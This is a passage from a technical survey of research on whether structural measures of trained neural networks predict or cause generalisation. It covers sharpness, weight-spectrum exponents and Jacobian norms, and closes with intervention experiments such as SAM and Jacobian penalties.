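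The size of the perturbation mattered more than the choice between total curvature and curvature in the steepest direction. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, total adaptive curvature at the minimum ordered 55% of pairs wrongly, worse than guessing. Average-case adaptive sharpness, measured with random changes to each weight that were typically half the size of the weight, ordered 13% wrongly. The next table combines this large-scale sharpness with the function norm. BN stands for batch normalisation, and the last column gives results for a linear fit of the gap to both measures.

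| Networks | Wrong pairs, sharpness alone | Wrong pairs, function norm alone | Contradiction rate, both | R-squared, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, SGD | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, SGD | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% | 0.97 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100, AdamW | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 0.82 |
| WideResNet without BN, CIFAR-100, SGD | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 0.32 |
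| Four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled, SGD | 36.1% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| The same four, SGD and AdamW pooled | 33.5% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 0.32 |

The contradiction rate makes the combination look better than it is, because it ignores every pair on which the two measures disagree. Suppose two measures each order 80% of pairs correctly and make independent mistakes. They agree on 68% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%, so the contradiction rate is 4/68, or about 6%. This is lower than the 20% error rate of each measure alone, but neither measure has improved, and the combination makes no prediction for the 32% of pairs on which they disagree.

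The linear fits don't have this problem, since they use every network. For VGG13, R-squared was 0.82 with sharpness alone, 0.30 with the function norm alone and 0.97 with both, so the function norm clearly explains some variation that sharpness doesn't.

Flatness may help predict the generalisation gap because it reflects a network's confidence. Cheng and colleagues define the gap by the cross-entropy loss, so a network with large logits can have a large gap without misclassifying more images. This explanation could be tested by adjusting each network's confidence before measuring the gap, as Forouzesh and colleagues did in their study of output sensitivity.

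The combination failed for WideResNet without batch normalisation. All sixteen pairs of measures had contradiction rates of at least 27.7%, and in the table's linear fit, greater sharpness went with a *smaller* generalisation gap. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether such networks require better measures or a third factor.

### Same measure, opposite results

The two studies used almost the same measure on ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, the measure ordered 13.3% of pairs wrongly, which corresponds to a tau of 0.73. In the second, Andriushchenko and colleagues calculated unnormalised average-case adaptive sharpness by changing each weight by typically 40% of its size, and found a tau of −0.31.

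One study used the gap in loss and the other used the test error, but their results probably differ mainly because of the choice of networks. Cheng and colleagues varied settings that largely control the noise in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues also varied augmentation and mixup, and their correlation did not hold across groups that differed in these settings.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrow claim, that flatter minima usually go with better generalisation among convolutional networks trained from scratch on the same data, with the same augmentation, until they fit that data almost completely. The claim also requires an adaptive measure and large enough perturbations, and it has exceptions, such as WideResNet without batch normalisation. For small vision Transformers the evidence is mixed, with a tau of about 0.47 for sharpness alone on CIFAR-100 but only negative values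 on CIFAR-10. For fine-tuned models, flatness predicted accuracy poorly on ordinary test data and was often misleading on unusual images. The only language results in these tests come from BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, so they provide little evidence about whether flatness could distinguish language models of different sizes or with different training data.

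## Can the weights alone show how good a model is?

Sharpness, margins and the Jacobian norm require data, but developers often keep the training data of large language models private. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, predict model quality from the weights alone. They measure how the strength of each layer is spread over different directions, and expect good models to have some directions far stronger than the rest. Their measures rank models well within several series. But pooling networks of different depths can reverse the trend, and there is little evidence for current language models.

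### From a weight matrix to an exponent

Take a layer's weight matrix W and calculate the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. These are the squared singular values of W. In a matrix of independent random weights, nearly all eigenvalues lie within a limited range. Training pushes some of them far above it, and Martin and colleagues describe this upper tail with a power law:

density of eigenvalues ∝ λ^(−α), for λ between λ_min and λ_max

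The exponent α shows how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. Raising a threshold tenfold leaves about a tenth as many eigenvalues above it if α is 2, and about a thousandth as many if α is 4. A small exponent therefore means a heavy tail, with some very large eigenvalues.

λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, and the fitting program picks the λ_min that gives the closest fit. With k eigenvalues above λ_min, the usual estimate is

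α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min)

For λ_min = 1 and eigenvalues of 2, 4 and 8, α is 1.72. For eigenvalues of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, it is 3.86.

The reasoning comes from statistical physics. As *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) explains, power laws appear in physical systems with very strong correlations, near a critical point. By analogy, a layer with a small α has learned correlations in the data at many scales. Martin and colleagues associate values near 2 with good generalisation, and values far above 6 with layers that have learned little or do not fit a power law. Later users often treat 2 to 6 as the healthy range and anything below 2 as a sign of overfitting. These ranges are interpretations of observed patterns, not theorems about test error. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which uses the measure, warns that networks with an α near or below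 2 can generalise poorly and that very well-trained models can have layers with a large α.

Norms describe the scale of the weights, while α describes the shape of their spectrum:

| Measure | Value for one layer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | log Σλ | Scale |
| Log spectral norm | log λ_max | Scale |
| Exponent | α | Shape |
| Weighted exponent | α log λ_max | Both |

A model's score is the average over its layers. Multiplying a matrix by 10 raises both log norms by 2 (in base 10) but leaves α unchanged, because the ratios between eigenvalues stay the same. So the rescaling of ReLU layers that changed the norm and curvature of the two-weight network doesn't affect α, but it can change the weighted exponent. If two layers have exponents of 3 and 2, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the average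 weighted exponent by 1.

### Public image and language models

Martin and colleagues applied these measures to hundreds of public models, using the test accuracies that others had reported. In the main series of ImageNet classifiers, better models had lower values:

| Series | R-squared, log spectral norm | R-squared, weighted exponent | Tau, log spectral norm | Tau, weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
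| VGG | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet (5 models) | 0.90 | 0.96 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet, larger set (19 models) | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet (4 models) | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

These correlations are strong, but the models within a series differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate. Any number that falls steadily with depth would score −1. With only four models, a perfect ranking would also occur by chance one time in 24. The larger ResNet set is the most informative, and the weighted exponent does somewhat better than the norm on it. The comparison omits the plain average of α, which Martin and colleagues say predicts trends within such series less well. They recommend it for telling poorly trained models from well-trained ones.

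They also advise caution when comparing very different architectures. In VGG networks, α rose from about 2 to 5 across the convolutional layers. In the deepest ResNet it stayed near 2 until close to the end of the network, and in DenseNets it reached 8.

A broader summary covers 108 models from 17 architectures. It includes only architectures in which the measures correlated positively with test error, so it can't show how often the measures fail. The differences between the four measures in that summary were also very small.

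The language models produced an important exception. According to Martin and colleagues, OpenAI trained the original GPT on a deficient dataset and GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers, on a larger and better one. The norms and the weighted exponent nevertheless favour GPT:

| Model | Log spectral norm | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| GPT2-small | 2.54 | 9.62 |
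| GPT2-medium | 2.58 | 9.74 |
| GPT2-large | 1.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.92 | 7.17 |

Martin and colleagues explain that some of GPT's layers have abnormally small norms, which they call scale collapse. The plain exponent, α, ranks GPT and GPT2-small in the expected order, since it stays at or below 6 in GPT2-small but reaches 12 in GPT. However, its average barely differs among the three largest GPT-2 models (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). The weighted exponent works for comparing those models and the plain exponent for comparing GPT with GPT2-small, but Martin and colleagues already knew which models were better when they chose which exponent to use.

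A compressed ResNet20 raises a similar problem. Compression lowered its test accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02% and slightly raised its average α, as the theory predicts. But the original network had two layers with an α far above 6 and the compressed one had none, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign that compression improved the network. The theory could therefore be used to explain either a fall or a rise in accuracy.

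### The contest networks

The 2020 contest provided a better test, because its public networks came in groups of equal depth. Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 Network-in-Network models trained on SVHN in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*. Networks within a group differed in batch size, dropout and weight decay, although some groups varied only one or two of these. The table shows Kendall's tau between each measure and test accuracy. If lower values of these measures indicate better models, every entry should be negative.

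| Group | Log spectral norm | α | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.41 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, weight decay | 0.73 | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, no weight decay | 0.73 | −0.52 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers, weight decay | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers, no weight decay | 0.59 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 0.61 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
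| SVHN, 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, one batch size | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, three batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 |
| SVHN, 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 | −0.75 |

The exponent's correlation has the expected sign in all ten groups, though it is weak in some. The spectral norm's correlation has the wrong sign in nine groups, and the tenth shows no relationship. This agrees with the grid of Jiang and colleagues, where more dropout increased the spectral norms but shrank the generalisation gap.

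Pooling all the SVHN networks reverses both trends, a case of Simpson's paradox. In the pooled set, more accurate networks have lower spectral norms, as the theory behind norms predicts, but also higher exponents, which contradicts the theory behind α. Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale measures reflect large changes to the architecture, such as depth, while shape measures reflect changes to training settings.

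The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. Only the SVHN set, with three different depths, shows the spectral norm tracking accuracy across depths. The CIFAR-10 networks ranged from four to nine layers, but pooling them reversed neither trend, so the spectral norm still rose with accuracy. Even the groups are not perfectly controlled, because the CIFAR-10 groups mix two widths for some layers.

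Martin and Mahoney argue that the weighted exponent works well because it combines the strengths of both components. It removes the reversal on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 its average tau within groups is 0.11, with the wrong sign, because the components cancel out. For example, of two networks with equal depth, the better one might have an α of 3 and a log spectral norm of 1.2, and the worse one an α of 4 and a log spectral norm of 0.9. Both products are 3.6, so the weighted exponent cannot distinguish the networks, although α alone would rank them correctly.

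The distance between the actual eigenvalues and the fitted power law is a cruder measure than α, but it did about as well on SVHN. Its average tau within groups was −0.66, compared with −0.63 for α. On CIFAR-10 it did worse, with −0.22 compared with −0.41. In the SVHN networks, α may therefore partly reflect whether a layer has a power-law tail at all, not just how heavy the tail is.

The same reversal could occur among public models, where depth and training settings vary together. Adding or removing one family could change the sign of the overall trend. A pooled correlation, such as the one between coupling and benchmark scores, should therefore be checked within each family. Averaging the within-family correlations avoids the reversal, but it does not justify using the measure to choose between two families.

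### Translation models and the two targets

Yang and colleagues extended the approach to language in 2022. They trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of training text, the learning rate, and the depth or width. They tried to predict each model's BLEU score, which compares its translations with human ones. They defined the generalisation gap as the score on training text minus the score on test text.

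When Yang and colleagues followed each network through training, shape measures mostly tracked test BLEU, while norms mostly tracked the gap between training and test performance. Norms probably tracked the gap because the weights and the gap both grow as training continues. The network's translations of new text improve, but its translations of training text improve faster. A growing norm then correctly indicates a larger gap but wrongly suggests a worse model. The team advises against reversing the norm's prediction, because the correlation had the opposite sign in other experiments.

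Some layers had no clear power-law tail, particularly when the fitted α was above 4. For these, the team used a power law with an exponential cut-off:

density of eigenvalues ∝ λ^(−β) e^(−cλ)

A larger c makes very large eigenvalues rarer. During training, c and the corresponding coefficient of a purely exponential fit had the highest median correlations with BLEU. But among public pretrained models, the ordinary power-law measures did better, so someone with a single unfamiliar model would not know which fit to trust.

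The overall trend also reversed, running opposite to the trends within groups, when Yang and colleagues included networks trained at the two highest learning rates. They respond that the theory applies to well-trained models and that poorly trained ones should not be allowed to bias the result. This seriously limits a method meant to assess models of unknown quality, because a user would have to know that a model is well trained before trusting the measure.

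The team also tested 51 public Transformers from eight series, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Shape measures generally did better than norms, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. The test was easy in one respect, because the team expected larger or deeper models to have lower values, and parameter count alone would have given the right order every time.

A set of 24 small BERT models, with six depths and four widths, shows one source of the errors. The coefficient c correctly predicted that wider models would be better, but wrongly predicted the same of shallower ones. The distance between the eigenvalues and the fitted curve predicted both trends correctly.

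### Newer language models

A program can also learn from examples which weights go with high accuracy, without assuming that a small exponent is good. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) did this with 120,000 small convolutional networks. Its predictors reached an R-squared above 0.98 using simple statistics of the weights. So weights alone can predict accuracy well, at least when the predictor has been trained on many similar networks.

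Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to 499 open language models. Their group includes Yang, so this is not an independent test. They estimate α for seven types of weight matrix in every block and compare the resulting profiles. To predict a model's benchmark score, they average the known scores of the three models with the most similar profiles, giving closer matches more weight. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models scored from 23 to 71 and the average prediction error was 1.95 points.

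But the profile also shows which base model a model was built on. In another experiment, researchers used it to identify the base model of 126 out of 128 derived models, and fine-tuning barely changed it. A model's three nearest neighbours are therefore probably often relatives built on the same base model, with similar scores. Averaging the relatives' scores might work nearly as well as using the profile. To test whether the profile predicts quality, researchers would have to leave out whole families and predict their scores from the other families.

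Zhang and colleagues tested the method within two families, using fine-tuned versions of Llama-13b and Llama-2-13b that had gained more than five points over their base models. Predicted and actual scores had a statistically significant rank correlation in seven of eight tests, all except Llama-2-13b on MMLU (p = 0.83). The paper gives no correlation coefficients for these tests. The seven significant results suggest that the profile contains some information beyond family membership. But the method does not test the original rule, because a neighbour's score can be a good prediction whether the neighbour's exponents are high or low.

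Wilson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, tried to explain why weight spectra predict quality. They derive a measure from the last layer's weights that, with its scale parameter set to the best value for each model, depends only on

½ log (arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

A lower value should mean a better model. The value is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal, so heavier tails do not necessarily lower it. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 among public ImageNet models. There was no correlation among Vision Transformers or networks with dropout before the last layer. The older heavy-tail measures did just as badly on both groups.

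For language models, a related version of the measure had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.66 among six Pythia models and −0.77 among six Qwen3.5 models, which were released in 2026. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so both results could be due to chance. Both series also range from small to large models, and ranking them by size alone might predict accuracy as well or better.

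Wilson and colleagues found much higher correlations, 0.986 and 0.965, between the measure and test error during the training of two Pythia models. However, both quantities change steadily over training. They also set the scale parameter using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the measure relied on test data in this experiment.

### Replacing layers with random weights

The most critical test comes from outside this group. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, replaced one layer of a trained network at a time and checked whether α changed along with performance. They began with 100 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, which averaged 96.8% accuracy and had average exponents between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer. A layer received either its own starting weights from before training or new random ones:

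| Replacement | Accuracy lost, first layer | Accuracy lost, fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own starting weights | 39.9 points | 1.4 points |
| New random weights | 86.9 points | 87.4 points |

The other layers had presumably adapted to the original starting weights, which would explain why new ones did so much more damage. Despite this difference, the exponents were spread over a similar range after both replacements, and many were far above 6 even when the network still worked well.

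Mason-Williams and colleagues then replaced the weights of larger pretrained models with random ones, one layer at a time, repeating this ten times per layer. The average rank correlations between the layer's α and the model's performance were −0.04 for GPT-2, −0.13 for GPT-2 Large, 0.01 for ResNet34 and −0.04 for a vision Transformer. For many layers of the GPT-2 models, random weights had little effect on performance, although most of these layers then had α values far outside the supposedly healthy range.

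This experiment refutes the idea that every layer of a good model must have an α between 2 and 6. It is weaker evidence about the average α of a whole model, because GPT-2 has about 50 matrices, and raising one exponent from 4 to 20 raises the average by only about 0.3. A large α in a random layer is also correct in one sense, since that layer is untrained. The experiment shows that a layer's α does not reveal how much the model depends on that layer, but it leaves open whether the average α can rank models trained in the usual way.

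Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the average exponent by training small MNIST networks with the exponents of all layers held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the ranges, and was 90.2% in the highest one. Networks with very different exponents can therefore generalise equally well. But fixing the singular values lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points compared with ordinary training, so these networks may not be representative of ordinary ones.

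Many good models may have exponents between 2 and 6 because common methods of choosing the starting weights lead to those values after training, not because good performance requires them. In small networks that began with different exponents, the exponent after training correlated with the one before it. Some networks that started above 6 stayed above 6 and learned the task well.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also confirmed the layer-replacement results on Pythia-1B, but they tested no recent language model. The studies of newer models come from groups that include developers of the approach, and none of these studies shows that α predicts quality across model families after controlling for size and training data.

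## Why does a correlation not show that the structure causes generalisation?

A structure causes good generalisation if changing it, and nothing else, would change how well the network does on new data. Mason-Williams and colleagues deliberately changed a structural measure by fixing the exponents of their small networks, then observed the effect on accuracy. Nearly all the other evidence so far comes from comparing networks that already differed. Several arrangements of cause and effect could produce the same correlation, and in most of them the structure does not cause the generalisation.

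### Five explanations for one correlation

Jiang and colleagues draw the first two arrangements in this table as diagrams. An arrow means "influences".

| Arrangement | Example | Correlation after fixing the known settings |
|---|---|---|
| Setting → measure → gap | A higher learning rate leads to a flatter minimum, which shrinks the gap | Weakens, because the measure varies less |
| Setting → measure, and setting → gap | A higher learning rate flattens the minimum and separately shrinks the gap | Disappears |
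| Unrecorded factor → measure, and unrecorded factor → gap | Better data or longer training improves both | Remains |
| Test performance → measure | Researchers tune the measure on test data | Remains |
| Measure → selection ← gap | Only fully trained networks enter the comparison | Remains |

Fixing the known settings therefore excludes only the second explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues found signs of this second explanation in their Transformers, where sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with test error. Training time belongs in the third row only if nobody records it. The quality of a language model's training data is much harder to record, so it remains a possible explanation for the correlation between coupling and benchmark scores.

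In the fourth case, the remedy is to calculate the measure without the test data. Wilson and colleagues set a parameter of their spectral measure using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the measure already included some information about test error.

Selecting which networks to study can also create a correlation, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose that networks have either large or small weights, that they either learn general patterns or don't, and that all four combinations are equally common. A network with small weights that learns no general patterns can't fit its training images, so a study of fully trained networks excludes it. All the remaining networks with small weights generalise, but only half of those with large weights do. Small weights are therefore correlated with good generalisation among the networks studied, although the two are unrelated in the full set.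 Jiang and colleagues discarded fewer than 5% of their networks, which limits this effect, but it can be larger in studies that discard more.

Training settings could affect generalisation by changing the network's structure, or they could affect the two separately. The structure contributes to generalisation only in the first case. Holding the settings fixed, as in the tests of fractal dimension, can hide that contribution because only the differences between random seeds remain. Even a correlation among networks that differ only in their seed would not show that the structure causes generalisation, because a lucky starting point could make a network both flatter and more accurate for separate reasons.

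### A valid bound without a causal effect

Even a proven bound on the error that contains the norm of the weights does not show that the norm causes generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues show why with the example of the support vector machine, a much older and simpler classifier than a neural network.

The classifier gives each input x a score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of its features weighted by w, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With labels y of +1 and −1, training picks the w with the smallest norm for which

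y ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example

The nearest training example is then at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes. If no input is longer than ρ, theory gives an upper limit on the true risk that rises with ρ‖w‖ and falls with the number of training examples. The number of features doesn't appear in this limit.

For inputs on a line with ρ = 10, training gives w = 0.5 if the nearest examples of the two classes lie at 2 and −2, so ρ‖w‖ is 5. If they lie at 0.5 and −0.5, training gives w = 2, and ρ‖w‖ is 20. Having the classes closer together makes the problem harder and the norm larger, so the norm could correlate well with the error across many datasets.

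Multiplying the first classifier's w by ten after training raises ρ‖w‖ from 5 to 50, but every score keeps its sign, so the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes. Dividing w by ten instead lowers ρ‖w‖ to 0.5, again without changing any predictions, but the bound no longer applies because the training scores have fallen below 1. The norm was informative only because of how training had set it. Dziugaite and colleagues describe norms as an effect of the data and the training method interacting.

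They don't conclude that such bounds are useless. The best explanation can depend on which situations it has to cover. With far more examples than features, the number of features alone explains why the classifier generalises, and the details of the training rule are irrelevant. If the classifier continues to do equally well as the number of features grows, that explanation fails, and one based on distance to the boundary may succeed. Requiring a measure to survive every possible intervention would rule out some that work well across a useful range of ordinary training runs.

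### Why interventions are hard to interpret

Rescaling a finished classifier is easy, but most measures have no equivalent of a dial. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a measure results from the data, the model and the training procedure together, and researchers can't set it to any value they like. The usual substitute is a penalty:

new loss = training loss + strength × measure

Penalising the measure during training may fail to improve accuracy even if the structure does cause generalisation, for at least two reasons. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, so that training fails to lower the measure or fits the data badly. Or ordinary training may already keep the measure low, which makes the penalty redundant. Jiang and colleagues consider this second problem more serious, because nobody can remove the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions to run a clean comparison.

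Even if penalising a structural measure improves generalisation, the change in structure may not be the cause, because a penalty rarely changes only one thing. For example, a penalty on the derivatives of the logits also discourages large logits, and less confident networks may train differently. A penalty also adds a setting to tune, which gives the method more chances to produce a good result.

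### Penalising the Jacobian

Researchers who change a structural measure directly during training have most often used the Jacobian norm, adding the average of ‖J‖² to the loss. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared this penalty with weight decay in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The strength of each was chosen using a separate validation set, and the tests used five random draws of training images and starting weights. The Jacobian penalty always gave better results.

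*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) reports that as the penalty grew, the Jacobian norm fell and test accuracy rose, both in a fully connected network on MNIST and in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It also finds that several common regularisation methods lower the norm, although they are not designed to. This supports the worry about duplication and may explain why those methods work.

The results in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) are less encouraging. The penalty made the Jacobian norm about ten times smaller, but for ordinary MNIST test images the paper reports only that accuracy did not suffer. If the norm itself had a strong effect, a tenfold reduction should have clearly improved accuracy, unless the networks were already too accurate on MNIST to improve much. Accuracy did improve on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, as it also did with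 weight decay and dropout.

In *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019), penalising the Jacobians of a WideResNet's inner layers lowered its CIFAR-10 test error in settings that usually harm generalisation, such as a low learning rate or no data augmentation. One would expect this if the penalty supplied something that better training settings normally provide.

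How much the penalty reduces the norm is a poor guide to how much it helps. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) studies a different target, the gap between training and test error on images that an attacker has altered to mislead the network. On MNIST, the penalty cut the norm from 1,280 to as little as 3.1, and overall the gap shrank. But at a penalty strength of 0.01, the gap was slightly larger than the 12.6% without any penalty.

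A smaller Jacobian isn't always better. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) describes two penalties for Transformers that generate images by removing noise. One strengthened the directions useful for reconstructing clean images, and the other weakened directions that were already weak. Using both gave the best FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones, but strengthening the useful directions too much made it worse. This agrees with the earlier evidence that it matters which input changes a network reacts to. It also fits Newhouse and colleagues' finding that a tight limit on sensitivity made their language models much less accurate.

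Together, these experiments make the causal evidence for the Jacobian norm stronger than for most measures, but that evidence is limited to small image classifiers, mainly those trained without other regularisation.

### Seeking flat minima

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method (SAM) designed to find flat minima. SAM is designed to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, rather than the loss at those weights. Worst-case sharpness is based on the same quantity. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM moves a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, then updates the original weights using the gradient calculated there. The paper reports better generalisation, which looks like direct evidence that flatness helps.

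Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested that interpretation on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. There are 100 training examples. They measured sharpness by the total curvature of the loss and studied four kinds of two-layer network:

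| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, which can keep the unit's output at zero until its input passes a threshold. With biases, a network can memorise the training data by using a separate unit for each example, which responds only if all 30 input numbers match that example. This network fits the training data perfectly and outputs zero for everything else. Another network has four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and gives the correct output for every input.

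Both can be equally flat. In each network, exactly one unit is active for any training example. Let r be that unit's output and ±1/r the weight that multiplies it, so that the final output is ±1. For half the mean squared error, the total curvature is the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, which is

r² + (30 + 1)/r²

in both cases. The 30 comes from the input numbers and the 1 from the bias. The lowest possible value is about 11.1, and Wen and colleagues prove that no perfect fit is flatter. Flatness therefore can't distinguish the network that memorises from the one that has found the rule. Without biases, a unit responds to about half of all inputs and can't single out one example, so memorising in this way is impossible.

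In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay did, but generalised much worse. The last row of the table is more surprising. There too, some of the flattest solutions memorise the training data, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly, so something other than low sharpness must have led it there. Wen and colleagues don't identify what that is, and their networks are far simpler than those used in practice, but the result shows that SAM's success elsewhere doesn't prove that flatness was responsible.

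### Is flatness necessary?

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) pushed networks towards sharp minima by subtracting relative flatness, a measure that is low at flat minima, from the training loss. With this penalty on throughout training, the validation accuracy of a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% at best. A vision Transformer on ImageNet-100 reached 38%, compared with 43%. When they switched the penalty off partway through training, accuracy recovered to its normal level, and on CIFAR-10 relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

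They conclude that flatness is necessary for good generalisation. But the penalty may have harmed training in another way. For a network whose final layer has weights W and receives signals φ, the measure is

‖W‖² × average of (1 − Σ p²) ‖φ‖²

where p are the predicted probabilities. Like the Jacobian norm after the softmax, it shrinks as predictions become more confident. Raising the measure therefore rewards uncertainty, while the ordinary loss rewards confident, correct answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, and it makes the drop in accuracy hard to attribute to sharpness.

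Han and colleagues' other intervention, on neural collapse, is easier to interpret. In neural collapse, the signals entering the final layer form a tight cluster for each class, with the clusters far apart. Researchers often see this in networks that generalise well, and the winning entry in the 2020 contest used a related clustering index, though from a different layer. When Han and colleagues penalised tight clustering in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the clusters loosened but validation accuracy did not change. Good generalisation therefore did not depend on tight clustering in this network.

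Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, challenges the claim about flatness with a task that shows grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later. Small Transformers learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113, from 30% of all possible pairs. Not one of 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, whatever the value of ρ. With weight decay, either alone or together with SAM, 99% of 200 runs did. These are the averages over five runs for a one-layer Transformer and the divisor 113:

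| Training | Accuracy on new pairs | Largest curvature | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 31% | 0.0021 | 48.0 |
| SAM alone (ρ = 0.01) | 31% | 0.0007 | 8.8 |
| Weight decay alone | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |

The networks that generalised were about 80 times sharper than the ones trained with SAM, as measured by largest curvature. So flatness isn't sufficient for generalisation, and by this definition it isn't necessary either. But the networks with weight decay were about as flat as those with SAM by the measure Han and colleagues use, so this experiment doesn't refute their narrower claim that *relative* flatness is necessary.

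Harwani explains the role of weight decay using nearly the same pair of solutions that Wen and colleagues studied. The memorising network needs a unit for every training example, so its weight norm grows with the training set. For 30 input numbers, 100 examples and r = 1, its squared norm is 87,200, compared with 16 for the four-unit network that generalises. Weight decay therefore favours the four-unit network, although flatness does not. This doesn't show that a low norm causes generalisation in general, and Harwani cites work in which another optimiser found generalising solutions with much higher norms.

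Flatness still mattered for speed. Combined with weight decay, SAM reached high accuracy in up to four times fewer passes through the data. Since each SAM step requires a second gradient calculation, the saving in computation is closer to a factor of two. A stability argument offers a possible reason. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a minimum only if the curvature c in the steepest direction satisfies ηc < 2. For SAM, the condition is approximately

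ηc(1 + γc) < 2

where γ grows with ρ. If η and γ are both 0.1, gradient descent can stay at minima with a curvature of up to 20, but SAM only at those with a curvature of up to 10. A memorising solution with a curvature of 15 would hold the first method and not the second. SAM also sped up learning on small image and text tasks, but those experiments did not separate the causes of generalisation.

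### Penalties in Transformer-like models

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, took one measure through both steps, first correlation and then intervention. They studied CRATE, a relative of the Transformer whose designers intended each layer to compress its signals and set many of them to zero. The measure scores how far the layers achieve this:

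number of non-zero signals × constant + spread within chosen subspaces − overall spread

Lower values of the measure should mean a smaller generalisation gap. It was tested on CIFAR-10 networks of one width that differed in batch size, learning rate, dropout rate and variant of CRATE. Among these networks, it had an overall tau of 0.445 and a granulated score of 0.362, the highest of the 23 measures tested. Most of its advantage came from ranking the four variants, where it scored 0.71. The path norm, which did fairly well among convolutional networks, had a tau of −0.19 here.

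They then added the measure to the training loss:

| Variant | CIFAR-10 accuracy without penalty | Gain from penalty (points) | CIFAR-100 accuracy without penalty | Gain from penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 76.9% | 0.74 | 43.4% | 1.13 |
| CRATE-N | 81.5% | 0.39 | 55.1% | 0.51 |
| CRATE-T | 85.5% | 0.03 | 60.6% | 0.10 |
| CRATE | 86.7% | 0.12 | 62.4% | 0.12 |

All eight accuracies rose, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if each change were a coin flip. But Hu and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and kept the best, and the smallest gain was three images out of 10,000. The differences between variants are far larger, at almost 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100. The penalty therefore changed accuracy much less than changing the architecture did, although the measure's correlation with the gap came mostly from differences in architecture. We would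 expect this if the architecture influenced both the measure and the gap. It could also mean that the penalty, which they applied only to the last layer, was too weak.

As training progressed, the measure generally rose in every layer, even though lower values are supposed to be better. This is further evidence against a simple causal reading. Hu and colleagues suggest that untrained networks compress too much and that training restores useful information. They limit their conclusions to CRATE because the measure is not properly defined for standard Transformers.

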